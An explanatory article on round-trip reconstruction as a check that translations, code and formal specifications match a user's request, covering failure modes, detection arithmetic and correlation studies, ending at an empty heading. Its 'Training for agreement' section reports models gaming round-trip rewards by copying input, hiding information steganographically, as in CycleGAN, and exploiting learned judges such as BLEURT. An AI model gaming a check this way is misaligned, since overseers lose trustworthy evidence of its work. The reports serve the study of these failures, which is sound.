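# Round-trip reconstruction as a check that a model understood the user's intent

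## How a round-trip check works

A round-trip check tests whether a translator or computer system understood a request. It regenerates the request from the output (a translation, a program, a database query, a formal specification) and compares the result with the original. A difference in meaning is evidence of an error at some step. The method developed in work on survey questionnaires. Researchers now apply it to language models, largely because people often ask a model for something they cannot read themselves, such as a letter in Finnish or a page of code.

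In *claimcheck*, Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) show one run from start to finish. The requirement is a method that removes the front element of an array `a` and returns the resulting array `c`. The contract meant to express this is written in Dafny, a programming language whose verifier proves that code meets its contract. The contract's key line is `ensures a[0..a.Length - 1] == c[..]`. This slice starts at index 0 and stops before the last element, so it drops the last element instead of the first. (The correct slice is `a[1..]`.) The contract still passes Dafny's verifier, because a program that drops the last element satisfies it. A language model then describes the contract in plain English, without seeing the requirement, and writes that `c` contains all elements except the last. A second model compares this description with the requirement and reports that they remove different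 elements.

The *forward step* turns the request into an output. Some fields call this step *formalization* when the output is formal, such as a logical formula, a statement in Lean (a language for machine-checked mathematics) or a Dafny contract, and *semantic parsing* when it turns an ordinary question or command into an executable query or logical form. The *reverse step* turns the output back into a request, or a description of one, called the *reconstruction*. A reconstruction in the requester's own language is a *back-translation*, whether the output was a Finnish sentence or a Dafny contract. In the final step, the *comparison*, a person, a model, a test suite or a solver checks whether the original and the reconstruction mean the same thing.

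### Origin in questionnaire research

The method became well known as back-translation in cross-cultural psychology, where researchers needed questionnaires in languages they did not speak. One bilingual translates the text, and a second translates the result back without having read the original. The investigator then compares the two versions in the original language and discusses any discrepancies with both translators. Sinaiko and Brislin (1973) explained in *Evaluating Language Translations* that the method is appealing because the evaluator does not have to know the target language. Brislin (1970), in *Back-Translation for Cross-Cultural Research*, had 94 bilinguals at the University of Guam, with ten languages among them, translate or back-translate six essays. He was not the first to use back-translation, as Coulthard (2013) points out in *Rethinking Back-Translation for the Cross-Cultural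 Adaptation of Health-Related Questionnaires*, a thesis that rejects the practice, but his article brought it to a wide audience.

Brislin's procedure began one stage earlier, though, with writing a text that would be easy to translate. He passed on two colleagues' advice to use simple sentences, repeat nouns instead of using pronouns, and avoid metaphor. A user who types a request into a language model doesn't follow such rules, so the modern check has to handle ambiguities that a questionnaire writer could remove beforehand.

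### What can happen to a mistake

A mistake in the forward step does not always show up in the reconstruction. Oksanen (2026), in *INVAR-Agri*, studied this in translated manuals for farm machinery using *planted errors*, known mistakes that an experimenter inserts to measure detection. Suppose the English manual gives a service interval of 30 hours and the altered Finnish version gives 300. If the back-translation into English also gives 300, the mistake is a *carried error*, and an English reader can spot it. If the back-translation gives 30, the mistake is a *repaired error*. The reverse step has corrected it, so the English reader sees no problem, but the Finnish operator still reads 300. Oksanen also counts a garbled outcome, in which neither value appears, but does not credit it as a detection because a reviewer could not tell a corrupted sentence from a real error.

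In an early warning about repair, Sinaiko and Brislin noted that a good back-translator can "correct" a poor translation by making sense of it. Brislin also worried, as Coulthard recounts, that two translators may share a rule that pairs words which are not really equivalent, such as "amigo" and "friend", and apply it in both directions. The result is a *shared misreading*, a mistake that cancels itself out on the way back, so the check passes.

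The opposite failure is a *false alarm*, in which the check reports a mismatch even though the forward step was faithful. An incompetent back-translator or an overly strict comparison can cause one. When Sinaiko and Brislin had a helicopter and aircraft maintenance text translated into Vietnamese and back, a test that "Man A" performs in the "flight station" came back as a test carried out "while in flight". The meaning changed, but a reader can't tell from the two English versions alone which translator changed it.

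### Three layouts

The array example has the simplest layout, in which a request is turned into an output and back into a request, and the two requests are compared in the user's own language. Questionnaire translation has the same layout. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali, 2026) describes another example, Monty, a tool that turns English statements about Java code into executable assertions. In the paper's worked example, a programmer states that if the index is valid, the value at that index after an insertion will be the inserted element. One candidate assertion, put back into English, covers only indices "less than the list size before the insertion". A list also accepts an insertion at its end, where the index equals the size, so the candidate misses a case. This gap is easier to see in English than in the code, which differs from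 a correct version by little more than a comparison sign.

A solver can do the comparison if the loop runs one step further, from request to formula to request to formula. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) does this with Texas traffic and wildlife rules. A model turns a rule *x* into a formula *y*, describes *y* in English as *x′*, and turns *x′* into a second formula *y′*. An SMT solver, a program that checks whether any interpretation makes a set of logical formulas true, then looks for an interpretation under which *y* and *y′* differ. If none exists, the formulas are equivalent; otherwise, the solver can return one as a counterexample.

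This replaces a judgment about English with a decision about logic, but it leaves the original rule out of the comparison. If the array contract went through this loop, the wrong contract would yield an accurate description of itself ("all except the last"), the description would yield the same wrong contract, and the solver would confirm that the two contracts agree. The check catches a misreading only if the later steps fail to reproduce it. For this reason, Amrollahi and colleagues call agreement "necessary but not sufficient" and separately compare *x* with *x′* as a cross-check.

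The remaining layout starts from a finished artifact and involves no user request. In *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness*, Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin (2024) cut a region out of an existing program, have a model describe it in at most 128 characters, put that description in the gap as a comment, and have the model write the code again. For original code *x* and rewritten code *x′*, sim(*x*, *x′*) is 1 if the rewritten code passes all of the program's own unit tests and 0 otherwise. They draw three descriptions for each region and one reimplementation per description, and the score is the average of sim(*x*, *x′*).

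Such a score measures how well a model describes code and implements descriptions in general. It cannot show whether the model understood what a particular person wanted, because the description comes from the model and not from a person's request. Only a loop that starts from a given request can check whether the model understood it. The same limit applies to round trips that start from a randomly generated formula, and to *Can LLMs Compress (and Decompress)?* (2026), which applies the loop to program execution and requires the exact original to be recovered, not just an equivalent.

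Translation benchmarks use round trips to rank models. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) has models translate 100 English sentences into each of 29 languages and back. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge, 2026) sends each text through four languages in a row before returning it to English. Each round trip starts from a given text, so it does test how the model handles that text. But a ranking can be good even when many verdicts on single sentences are wrong, while a user checking one request needs the verdict on that request to be right.

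### Design choices

Much depends on whether the reverse step can see the original request. A *blind reverse step* runs without access to it. Amster and colleagues argue for a blind step because knowing the request biases how the model reads the specification. A model that has seen a request to sort a list tends to find sorting in whatever specification it reads next, and telling it to ignore the request may not work. The practical remedy is to run the reverse step in a separate call to the model with no shared context, as Burkert and colleagues and Amrollahi and colleagues also do.

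Hints of the request can remain even when it is left out of the prompt. Amster and colleagues strip the program body from each contract, because a reader could infer the intent from the implementation, but the contract in their array example still includes the method's name, `remove_front`. The model described the slice correctly anyway. In Allamanis and colleagues' loop, the surrounding code may make the missing part obvious, so they measure "lift", which is the score with the description minus the score with a comment saying only that something needs implementing. A lift near zero means that the description contributed nothing or that the task was too easy to need one. They also point out that if the forward model recites its input, the backward model can copy it and get a perfect score. A user's check has the same weakness whenever the output repeats the request, for instance in a comment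 at the top of generated code. Training can leak the original too, since a model that has learned a manufacturer's manuals may be able to fill in what a sentence should say without being shown it.

Another choice is whether to use the same model in both directions. Allamanis and colleagues prefer a single model, because a model that writes poor descriptions would make a good programming model paired with it look bad, and because one score then covers both skills. These reasons matter more for grading a model than for checking a request. The risk of a shared misreading is a reason to use different models, since a model that misreads a word in the forward step is likely to misread it the same way in the reverse step. A different model for the reverse step should help somewhat, but the two could still share a misreading, since Brislin's "amigo" problem involved two separate people.

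A person or a program then compares the reconstruction with the original. Sinaiko and Brislin read every word of the back-translated manuals and sorted the errors into six types of addition, omission, substitution and garbling. They noted that the error count did not measure how dangerous any error was. Oksanen uses fixed rules that search the back-translation for the planted number, unit or modal verb. Liu and colleagues have a model score how well the clauses of each text cover those of the other, average several scores, and discard candidates below 0.6. The assertion with the missing edge case scored 0.525. Test suites and solvers are stricter, but they need something executable or formal on both sides, and tests cover only the inputs they try. Allamanis and colleagues concede that a weak similarity measure can make the score arbitrary.

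The comparison also misses whatever the reconstruction leaves out. Another of Monty's candidate assertions scored a perfect 1.0, although evaluating it could crash the program when the inserted element is null. Its English description used the word "equal" for the two elements, as a person would, and only running the assertion exposed the fault.

In Bible translation, the reconstruction is meant to be literal. Door43's *What is a back translation?*, from a manual for people who check Bible translations, asks for a deliberately unnatural text that follows the words of the translation closely, so that the checker can see what is there. Idioms should be translated literally, and if a word has changed its sense since its last appearance, the back-translator can note the other sense in brackets, as in "come (go)". For the same reason, Oksanen's prompt tells the model not to "correct, complete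 or improve the content". Skorobogat and colleagues report that current models do follow an instruction to translate faithfully, and reproduce awkward phrasing instead of smoothing it over.

Literal reconstructions expose more mistakes, but they also differ from the original in more harmless ways, which the comparison has to ignore. Burkert and colleagues give full marks when "raining cats and dogs" comes back as "raining heavily". Amster and colleagues remove some harmless differences before the comparison by telling the model in the reverse step to leave out structure that carries no meaning, such as a double negation. But this instruction is close to asking the model to repair mistakes, which would hide them from the check.

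### The direct check, and two methods that look similar

An obvious alternative to a round trip is a *direct check*, in which a judge reads the request and the output together and decides whether they agree. It needs fewer steps and has no reverse step that could repair an error before the judge sees it. Oksanen trained two versions of the same small language model, one to back-translate the manuals and the other to read both languages side by side and answer either "Same meaning" or "Check:" followed by the difference. Amster and colleagues compared their two-step method with a single call given all the material at once.

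There are two arguments for using a round trip instead of judging the output directly. The first is that a judge who knows what the output should mean tends to find that meaning in it, a bias that Amster and colleagues describe. The second, from Burkert and colleagues, is that judging a translation directly takes a judge at least as good in the target language as the model under test. Such a judge may not exist for a language like Kinyarwanda, whereas comparing English with English is easy. This second argument is weaker than it looks, because the round trip only moves the work of reading Kinyarwanda from the judge to the reverse step, where poor reading causes different kinds of errors.

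The word "back-translation" also has another use, which has nothing to do with checking. Developers of translation systems run text backwards through a model to manufacture extra pairs of sentences for training, a practice that Skorobogat and colleagues trace to work from 2016. Formalization has its own version: as Amster and colleagues recount, researchers noticed that a model translated formal mathematics into English far more reliably than the reverse, and proposed using this to produce training data. No request is at stake there and no comparison need follow. (The two uses can meet. The makers of one collection of Lean problems back-translated each formal statement and asked a model whether it still posed the original problem, which is a round-trip check serving as a filter on training data.)

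Majority voting, often called self-consistency, is easier to confuse with a round trip because it also treats agreement as evidence. A system samples several answers to the same request and keeps the most common one. It compares the answers only with each other, so if a model reads "front" as "last" in four samples out of five, the vote selects the misreading. A round trip on any of those four would at least show the word "last" to the user who had asked for "front". Some systems combine the two methods. Amrollahi and colleagues describe one that generates several formalizations of a mathematical statement and chooses among them by their agreement with each other and by how closely each one's back-translation resembles the original.

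## What a matching reconstruction can and cannot prove

A matching reconstruction shows that the output kept enough information to recover the request. If a model wrote the same line of code for "remove the first element" and "remove the last element", a reconstruction based only on that line would be wrong for at least one of the two requests.

A system may reconstruct a request word for word and still have misunderstood it. Suppose a system swaps "first" and "last" both when it writes code and when it reads code. Asked to remove the first element, it writes a program that removes the last, then describes that program as removing the first. The reconstruction matches the request, but the program is wrong. In symbols, let *f* be a correct forward step, *g* a correct reverse step that undoes *f*, and *s* the swap. The faulty system writes *f*(*s*(*x*)) for a request *x* and reads an output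 *y* as *s*(*g*(*y*)), so its reconstruction is *s*(*g*(*f*(*s*(*x*)))) = *s*(*s*(*x*)) = *x*. Any other consistent scrambling of meanings also passes if the reverse step undoes it, and testing more requests would not reveal the error, however many were tested.

In information theory, the same result takes the form of an inequality. The *mutual information* between two things measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. A blind reverse step has only the output to work from, so the reconstruction cannot share more information with the request than the output does. A good reconstruction therefore shows that the output kept at least as much information about the request as the reconstruction contains. This limit doesn't apply to a reverse step that can see the request, which could produce a perfect reconstruction even if the output were blank. But mutual information doesn't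 change when all the outputs are consistently relabeled, so it cannot distinguish a correct system from one that swaps "first" and "last".

*Opt-Verifier* (2026) describes a system that turns word problems into mathematical optimization models. The system converts each model back into an abstract structure and compares this with the structure taken from the problem. The paper analyses this round trip using mutual information and presents agreement between the two structures as a condition that a correct model must meet. This leaves open how many incorrect models also meet it.

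A match proves more when the reverse step reads the output as its real audience will. Suppose a back-translator reads Finnish exactly as a Finnish machine operator does, and the comparison is always correct. Then a match shows that the operator will understand what the English author meant. So the user of a round-trip check has to trust the reverse step and the comparison instead of the forward step.

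Šekrst and Geld (2026) make a similar argument in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* about a tool for reading a language model's internal states. One part of the tool describes an activation (a vector of numbers representing the model's state at one layer) in English, and another part tries to rebuild the vector from the description. For example, a description might say that a state fires on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The list of words may be enough to rebuild the vector. In that case, the reconstruction would be just as good even if the claim about softening bad news were false or missing.

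The tool's developers at Anthropic deleted single claims about the input text from such descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims hurt the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, which suggests that the score rewards truth. But deleting false claims related to the text also hurt it more than deleting unrelated false ones. Šekrst and Geld conclude that the score rewards closeness to the right vector, and that true claims score well because they are usually the closest. Both trends were noisy, and the experiment didn't cover the claims in dispute, which are about what the model was doing.

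Some researchers prefer a test that changes the model's internal state and checks how its output changes. When a model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, researchers replaced its internal representation of Texas with one of California, and it answered "Sacramento". The equivalent test for a program is to run it. If it is given `[1, 2, 3]` and returns `[1, 2]`, it did not remove the first element, even if it was described as doing so.

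### How a wrong reading passes

One would expect repaired errors mostly where the mistake is absurd. Suppose a recipe calls for an oven at 180 degrees and the translation has 1,800. A model that has processed thousands of recipes may well put 180 back into the English. If the translation had said 160, nothing would look odd, and the back-translation would probably say 160 too. (Oksanen's planted errors measure how often repair really happens.)

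Shared misreadings often come from words that look equivalent. A German *Billion* is a million million, which English calls a trillion. If one translator turns "one billion euros" into "eine Billion Euro" and another turns that back into "one billion euros", the English author sees the right figure even though the German text gives one a thousand times too large.

The reverse step can also be too vague to show the mistake. For example, a shop accepts returns "within 30 days", and a model codes this as `days < 30`, which refuses a return on day 30. Another model then describes the code as accepting returns "within 30 days". People use that phrase loosely for both `days < 30` and `days <= 30`, so comparing the two English texts cannot show which condition the code uses. Requiring the reverse step to state what happens on days 29, 30 and 31 would expose the error.

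Copying part of the request into the output can also hide a misreading, for example when a translation leaves a difficult sentence in English. Allamanis and colleagues limited descriptions to 128 characters, which prevents a model from reciting a long piece of code. But the regions they cut from open-source projects ran from 32 to 384 characters, so a model could still copy those within the limit in full.

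Finally, the request may misstate what the user wants. A shop manager who hopes to win back lapsed customers asks for everyone who bought nothing last year. The query and its back-translation are both faithful to her request, but the list includes people who first became customers this January. Reading the request in other words may help her notice this, but the back-translation will still match what she asked for. Legal rules that depend on other rules can have the same problem. Amrollahi and colleagues formalize each statute by itself, so a formula can match the text of one section and still misstate the law because a definition or an exception is in another section.

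### How a right reading fails

The check can fail even when the original formula is correct, because the back-translation can introduce an error. Amrollahi and colleagues could not get some rules to agree by any method, including exception clauses, which lift a duty under some condition. The back-translation restated the exception as a positive rule, and the next formalization then encoded the inverted meaning.

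Some material is also harder to describe. Shebzukhov (2026), in *Improving Lean4 Autoformalization via Cycle Consistency Fine-tuning*, trained a small model to write mathematical statements in Lean and scored each round trip by how similar the back-translation was to the original. Number theory averaged 0.722 and calculus only 0.516. Shebzukhov explains that limits and similar concepts need long, complicated Lean code, which makes the back-translation noisier. The calculus formalizations may also have been worse, and the score does not separate the two causes.

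Harmless rewording causes false alarms even when both steps are accurate. The back-translations of the Texas statutes tended to reuse the names of the logical predicates, which made them wordier than the originals. Amrollahi and colleagues used a small model to test whether one text followed from the other, and it often classified the wordier version as a stricter rule. This label was more common among rules that had passed the solver's check (21.7%) than among those that had failed it (15.5%), so here it mostly reflected style.

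### From a match to a probability

For the check to detect an error, the error has to remain visible in the reconstruction and the comparison has to notice it:

detection rate = P(error is carried) × P(comparison notices it, given that it is carried)

If 72% of errors are carried into the reconstruction and the comparison detects 90% of those, the detection rate is 0.72 × 0.90, or about 65%. A perfect comparison would raise it only to 72%, because the remaining errors never appear in the reconstruction. Repair, shared misreadings, vague descriptions and copying lower the share of errors that are carried. The formula doesn't cover misstated requests, since the forward step made no mistake. It also leaves out cases where harmless rewording draws attention to an output that happens to contain a hidden error.

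Suppose the forward step gets 10% of requests wrong, and the check detects 65% of these errors but also flags 20% of faithful outputs. Out of 1,000 requests, 100 are wrong, and the check flags 65 of them and passes 35. Of the 900 right ones, it flags 180 and passes 720. So 755 outputs pass, and 35 of those are wrong, which is about 4.6%, or roughly half the original error rate. Of the 245 flagged outputs, only 65 are wrong, about 26.5%, so nearly three out of four flags are false alarms.

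In general, for an error rate *e*, a detection rate *d* and a false alarm rate *a*:

P(error | pass) = *e*(1 − *d*) / [*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)(1 − *a*)]

P(error | flag) = *ed* / [*ed* + (1 − *e*)*a*]

The table changes one of the three rates at a time.

| Case | Error rate | Detection | False alarms | Chance of error after a pass | Chance of error after a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10% | 65% | 20% | 4.6% | 26.5% |
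| Easier requests | 2% | 65% | 20% | 0.9% | 6.2% |
| Harder requests | 30% | 65% | 20% | 15.8% | 58.2% |
| Better detection | 10% | 90% | 20% | 1.4% | 33.3% |
| Worse detection | 10% | 30% | 20% | 8.9% | 14.3% |
| Fewer false alarms | 10% | 65% | 5% | 3.9% | 59.1% |

Catching more errors mainly makes a pass more reassuring, while raising fewer false alarms mainly makes a flag more informative. If the check caught only 20% of errors, the same as its false alarm rate, the chance of an error would be 10% after either result and the check would be useless. The error rate before the check matters as much as the check's quality, so an error can be more likely after a pass on a hard request than after a flag on an easy one.

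A small review of real outputs gives similar figures. One author of the Amrollahi et al. paper read 25 of the formalized statutes without having seen the solver's verdicts. A detail was wrong in 1 of the 14 formulas that had passed (7%) and 3 of the 11 that had failed (27%), so the other eight failures were false alarms. The true rates could be quite different, since the sample was small and the only annotator was an author.

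The calculation also assumes one attempt per request. Many systems generate several candidates and keep one that passes, which gives wrong candidates more chances to get through. *FormaRL* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) measured this risk for a direct check, in which a model judges whether a Lean statement agrees with the original problem. One judge rejected 92.2% of deliberately altered statements on a set of school and competition problems and 79.7% on undergraduate mathematics. If its decisions are independent, the chance that it rejects eight wrong candidates in a row is the single-attempt rate raised to the eighth power, or 52.3% and 16.3% respectively. In the starting case above, if the model misreads a request every time, a wrong answer would pass the check within eight attempts about 97% of the time. To avoid this, Huang and colleagues send the judge only the first candidate that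 compiles.

### Adding a second checker

Suppose every output goes through two checks, each with the same 65% detection rate and 20% false alarm rate. If their mistakes are independent, both miss an error 0.35 × 0.35 = 12.25% of the time. About 12 of the 100 wrong outputs and 576 of the 900 right ones then pass both checks, so the chance of an error after two passes drops to 2.1%. However, at least one check now flags 324 right outputs.

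If the second check makes the same mistakes as the first, the chance of an error stays at 4.6%. A second check lowers that chance only if it flags a larger share of the 35 errors that the first check missed than of the right outputs that passed. If it flags 20% of each, 28 wrong and 576 right outputs remain, and the chance of an error is still 4.6%.

That condition is hard to meet, because errors that escape one check are likely to escape others. A second model trained on similar text may correct the same absurd number or accept the same false equivalent. A vague phrase like "within 30 days" will mislead any checker that works only in English. Running the program on day 30 is likely to add more evidence than another back-translation, because the test run can fail in different ways.

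### Training for agreement

The analysis so far assumes that the model performing the forward step was not trained to pass the check. If developers reward a model whenever its output leads back to the original request, they train it to avoid the errors that the check detects, but not the others. In the starting case, ideal training of this kind would remove the 65 detectable errors per thousand requests and leave the 35 undetectable ones. The model's error rate would fall from 10% to 3.5%, but the check would detect none of the remaining errors.

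A model trained to maximize the round-trip score could also learn to pass by ignoring its instructions and reciting its input. Allamanis and colleagues thought this unlikely in an ordinary model, but warned that it could arise naturally from such training.

*CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler, 2017) describes a well-known early case, in which a system learned to turn aerial photographs into maps and maps back into photographs. Training rewarded it for producing realistic images and for recovering the original photograph. The recovered photographs showed details that the maps did not appear to contain. One had a pattern of black dots on a white roof where the map looked solid grey.

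The system had hidden the missing detail in the map as a faint pattern, invisible to the eye. Saving the map as a JPEG, which discards fine detail, destroyed the reconstruction. Chu and colleagues point out that one map fits a vast number of photographs, with different roof colours and trees in different places. A map with nothing hidden in it does not contain enough information to recover the photograph, so training for perfect recovery pushes the system to hide the rest there. They also found that adding a faint signal to almost any map could make the reverse step produce a photograph of their choice, so a map of the wrong place can yield a perfect reconstruction.

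A request often includes details that have no place in the code, such as a reason, a tone or an aside. Rewarding a model for recovering every word of the request encourages it to put those details in the code anyway. The tool that Šekrst and Geld criticize was also trained on reconstruction. Its developers concede that it could score well by quoting the original context or by writing text that only the reconstructor can decode, but they report that neither has happened so far. To guard against this, they first trained it on ordinary summaries and used a *KL penalty*, which discourages a model from drifting from its earlier behaviour. These measures keep the descriptions in readable English but don't make them true, and the rate of invented details stayed flat during training.

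Another common guard is to freeze the reverse step so that the two sides cannot develop an encoding that only they can interpret. Shebzukhov did this and added a KL penalty, and the average round-trip score on held-out problems rose from 0.513 to 0.669. But when the supposed Lean code looked like ordinary language, the frozen back-translator sometimes repeated the original statement word for word, which earned a perfect reward whatever the quality of the Lean. The same back-translator also produced the evaluation scores, so some of the gain may reflect a better fit to that particular back-translator. The model's prediction loss, measured using reference formalizations, got slightly worse, rising from 0.680 to 0.691. Shebzukhov recommends adding the Lean compiler to the reward.

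*Round-trip Reinforcement Learning* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains chemistry models with a reward equal to the probability that a frozen reverse step assigns to the original input, plus a bonus for output in a valid format. The bonus is high enough that an invalid output can never outscore a valid one, and the paper reports that this easily prevents the model from copying its input. That makes sense when the model turns an English description into a molecular formula, since a copy of the English would be invalid. When the input and output are both lists of molecules, however, a copy could also be valid, so the format check alone would not prevent copying. On one benchmark of molecules generated from descriptions, exact matches with the correct answer rose from 49.4% to 54.7%, so the training improved accuracy there as well as round-trip reconstruction.

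Attia and Fikri (2026), in *Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning*, show how much the method of comparing the original with the reconstruction matters. They trained one model, with no part held fixed, to translate English into languages such as Wolof and Central Aymara and back. When the reward was the overlap of characters and words between the two English texts, the forward translations moved closer to human ones. For Central Aymara, a score out of 100 for overlap with human translations rose from 24.4 to 28.1. When the reward came from BLEURT, a trained model that rates similarity of meaning, the reward rose but the translations collapsed because the translation model had learned to exploit BLEURT.

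The safeguards include a KL penalty, monitoring for repetition and copying, and a separate language model that measures how natural the forward translation is. The last showed an improvement in five of six languages. It can expose gibberish, but a fluent sentence with the wrong meaning would pass. The comparison with human translations is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the reverse step, but a user checking a single request has no such reference.

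Huang and colleagues had similar problems when they trained with a direct check instead of a round trip. Their full reward requires a Lean statement to compile and to satisfy a model judge. When they trained without the compiler check, the model learned to put the original English into its answer. The judge accepted 74.66% of these outputs, but only 0.27% compiled, and none passed both checks. Without the judge, the model wrote the same trivial statement for every problem, and it always compiled. As a further guard, they remove comments before giving the code to the judge.

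They also had people review samples by hand. The model judge accepted 50.4% of the trained model's compiled statements, and the reviewers accepted 38.8%. For an existing formalizer, the judge accepted 37.4% and the reviewers 25.0%. The judge's acceptance rate was about 12 points too high in both cases, so they found no evidence that training had taught their model to exploit the judge's errors.

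## Correlation studies: whether round-trip scores track quality in translation and code

In a correlation study, researchers score many outputs both by round trip and by a method they trust more, then measure how closely the two sets of scores move together. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. A negative value means outputs with higher round-trip scores tend to be worse.

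How useful such a correlation is depends on what the researchers compared. At the *system level*, each data point is one translation system or model, with its scores averaged over hundreds or thousands of texts. At the *item level*, each data point is a single sentence or request. A user checking one request needs evidence at the item level.

### Word overlap and the early verdict

For years the standard reference on whether round-trip scores track translation quality was Harold Somers's 2005 paper, *Round-Trip Translation: What Is It Good For?*, which concluded that they do so poorly. According to Moon, Cho and Park (2020), in *Revisiting Round-Trip Translation for Quality Estimation*, this conclusion came from a poor correlation between two BLEU scores, which measure how many words and short word sequences two texts share. One score compared each translation with a human translation of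 the same text, and the other compared the original with its round trip. If round trips tracked quality, translations that did well on one score should have done well on the other, but most did not. In 2006, van Zaanen and Zwarts used several systems for the reverse step to reduce the effect of any one system's faults, and reached the same conclusion.

BLEU was part of the problem. Moon and colleagues give the example of "We know it won't change students' behaviour instantly", which came back from German as "We know that it will not change student behavior immediately". The round trip kept the meaning but few of the word sequences, and it ranked 1,947th out of 1,997 by BLEU score. Somers wanted to repeat his experiment with human ratings. Aiken and Park did something similar in 2010. They had people rate both the translations and the round trips, and the two sets of ratings had a significant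 positive correlation.

(The same example also shows a limit that no better comparison would remove. The system translated "students" as *Schüler*, which usually means school pupils, while the human translator chose *Studenten*, who are at university. Both come back into English as "students", so the round trip cannot show which reading the German text has.)

The other problem was copying: older statistical systems often left difficult words untranslated, so those words matched the original perfectly after the round trip. *Distinguishing Lexical Deviation from Semantic Resilience in LLM-Based Round-Trip Translation* (Kopanov and Atanasova, 2026) reports that Zhuo and colleagues re-examined the method in 2023 and found that round-trip scores do correlate with the quality of the forward translation once copying is controlled for. They also found that adding the scores improves quality estimates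 for single sentences.

Modern neural systems can still copy text instead of translating it, so Skorobogat and colleagues go too far in saying that these systems lack the flaw. Crone, Power and Weldon (2020), in *Quality Estimation Using Round-Trip Translation with Sentence Embeddings*, found English sentences that a system had copied word for word into its "German" output, mostly names of books, people and institutions. Each scored a perfect match. In a 2026 study of translation from Pali, an ancient Indian language, one large language model often returned the Pali text instead of an English translation, and for two passages it still did so after repeated attempts. Any round-trip check needs a simple rule that compares the output with the input to catch these cases.

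### Comparing meaning instead of words

Moon and colleagues replaced BLEU with two measures based on language models. SBERT turns each sentence into a vector and measures the angle between the vectors, and BERTScore matches words in the two sentences by how similar their meanings are in context. Moon and colleagues tested both measures on systems from a 2019 translation competition, whose translations people had rated from 0 to 100. They used Google Translate to translate the systems' output back into the source language.

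For 22 English–German systems, the correlation between the average round-trip score and the average human rating was 0.951 with BERTScore and 0.797 with BLEU. The gap was wider for English–Czech, where the correlation was 0.473 with BERTScore and −0.625 with BLEU, so systems with higher round-trip BLEU scores tended to get lower human ratings.

The choice of reverse system mattered less than one might expect. Moon and colleagues tried eight German–English systems, the weakest of which was one whose training they had stopped early. With that system, the BLEU-based correlation fell to 0.509, but the SBERT-based one was still 0.908. Commercial systems did slightly better as the reverse step than a system that had won the competition for German–English. Moon and colleagues suspect that systems trained on the competition's data restored details the forward step had lost, as when "Kim Jong Un"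 was translated as "Kim" and then back as "Kim Jong Un".

For single sentences, the researchers took pairs of translations of the same sentence, one of which people had rated higher, and checked whether the round-trip score ranked them in the same order. The statistic is the share of pairs ranked correctly minus the share ranked incorrectly, so 0.194 means that about 60% of pairs were ranked correctly, compared with 50% by chance. The table gives the BERTScore results for five of the fifteen language pairs.

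| Translation | Systems compared | System-level correlation | Sentence-level statistic | Sentence pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Kazakh | 11 | 0.966 | 0.579 | 79% |
| English to German | 22 | 0.951 | 0.194 | 60% |
| German to English | 16 | 0.654 | −0.085 | 46% |
| English to Czech | 11 | 0.473 | 0.065 | 53% |
| English to Chinese | 12 | 0.071 | 0.056 | 53% |

The figures 0.951 and 0.194 are different kinds of statistics, so they can't be compared directly. Still, the method ranks 22 English–German systems almost as people do, yet it puts two translations of the same sentence in the wrong order four times out of ten. Single sentences are hard to score with any automatic measure. Even BLEU, which used a human translation for comparison, scored only 0.248 for English–German.

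Crone and colleagues got a worse result with a similar design. They took 7,000 English sentences with German translations that professional translators had rated. They used Google Translate to turn the German back into English, then used several models to compare the result with the original. The correlations with the human ratings ranged from 0.05 for BLEU to 0.10 for the best of the language models they describe in detail. A correlation of 0.10 accounts for 1% of the variation in the ratings. Kopanov and Atanasova note that Crone and colleagues found moderate correlations for English–Chinese, which beat a baseline method.

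Errors in the human ratings explain some of this failure. One German translation of a sentence about religious beliefs before 1890 reads "Wakan Tanka ist ein Wakan Tanka Wakan Tanka". The raters gave it 87 out of 100, while its round-trip score was far below average. In another case, the English sentence ended with a line of Chinese, and Crone and colleagues count the low round-trip score as a failure of their method because the German translation was supposedly a success. But the German leaves "Monkeys in chorus" in English and ends a sentence about roaring tigers and leopards with a clause about what to expect "when looking for certain criteria". The low round-trip score was correct, and the raters' score of 81 is hard to explain. Such noise in the ratings lowers any correlation, so 0.10 probably understates what the method can do.

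### Why systems are easier to rank than sentences

Round-trip scores track translation quality better over many sentences than on a single one, mostly because of averaging. Each score depends on the quality of the translation, but also on how well the reverse step happened to go and how the comparison treated the wording. Those last two effects can outweigh quality on a single sentence, but they largely cancel out over 2,000 sentences.

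Suppose that the quality of one system's translations varies from sentence to sentence with a standard deviation of 2 points, and that the reverse step and the comparison add random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. Across single sentences, the correlation between the round-trip score and quality is

2 / √(2² + 10²) ≈ 0.20

Now average each system's scores over 2,000 sentences, about the size of the English–German test. The random error in each average shrinks to 10 / √2000, or about 0.22 points. If the systems' true averages vary with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, the correlation across systems is

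0.8 / √(0.8² + 0.22²) ≈ 0.96

The same check, with the same errors, has a correlation of 0.20 on sentences and 0.96 on systems. The 0.20 figure is the one that applies to a user checking a single letter.

The system-level figure also depends on how different the systems are. If they vary by only 0.1 points instead of 0.8, the correlation drops to 0.41. When Moon and colleagues removed the weaker systems step by step until only the best four were left, the correlation moved towards zero or became negative for most language pairs. They also suggest that the highest correlations came mostly from languages with little training data, such as Kazakh, because the systems there differed widely and good ones were easy to tell from bad ones.

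Averaging removes only random error. If the reverse step always hides the same kind of mistake, averaging over 2,000 sentences won't reveal it. If all systems make that mistake equally often, their ranking stays correct and the correlation stays high, even though the check never catches the mistake. But if one system makes it more often, as with copying, the ranking becomes wrong.

Differences between languages also cause regular errors. *SemMT* (2020), a paper on testing translation software, points out that Chinese and Japanese nouns have the same form in the singular and plural. An English plural can therefore be translated correctly into Chinese and come back as a singular, which causes a false alarm.

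### Finding the worst passages in a large translation

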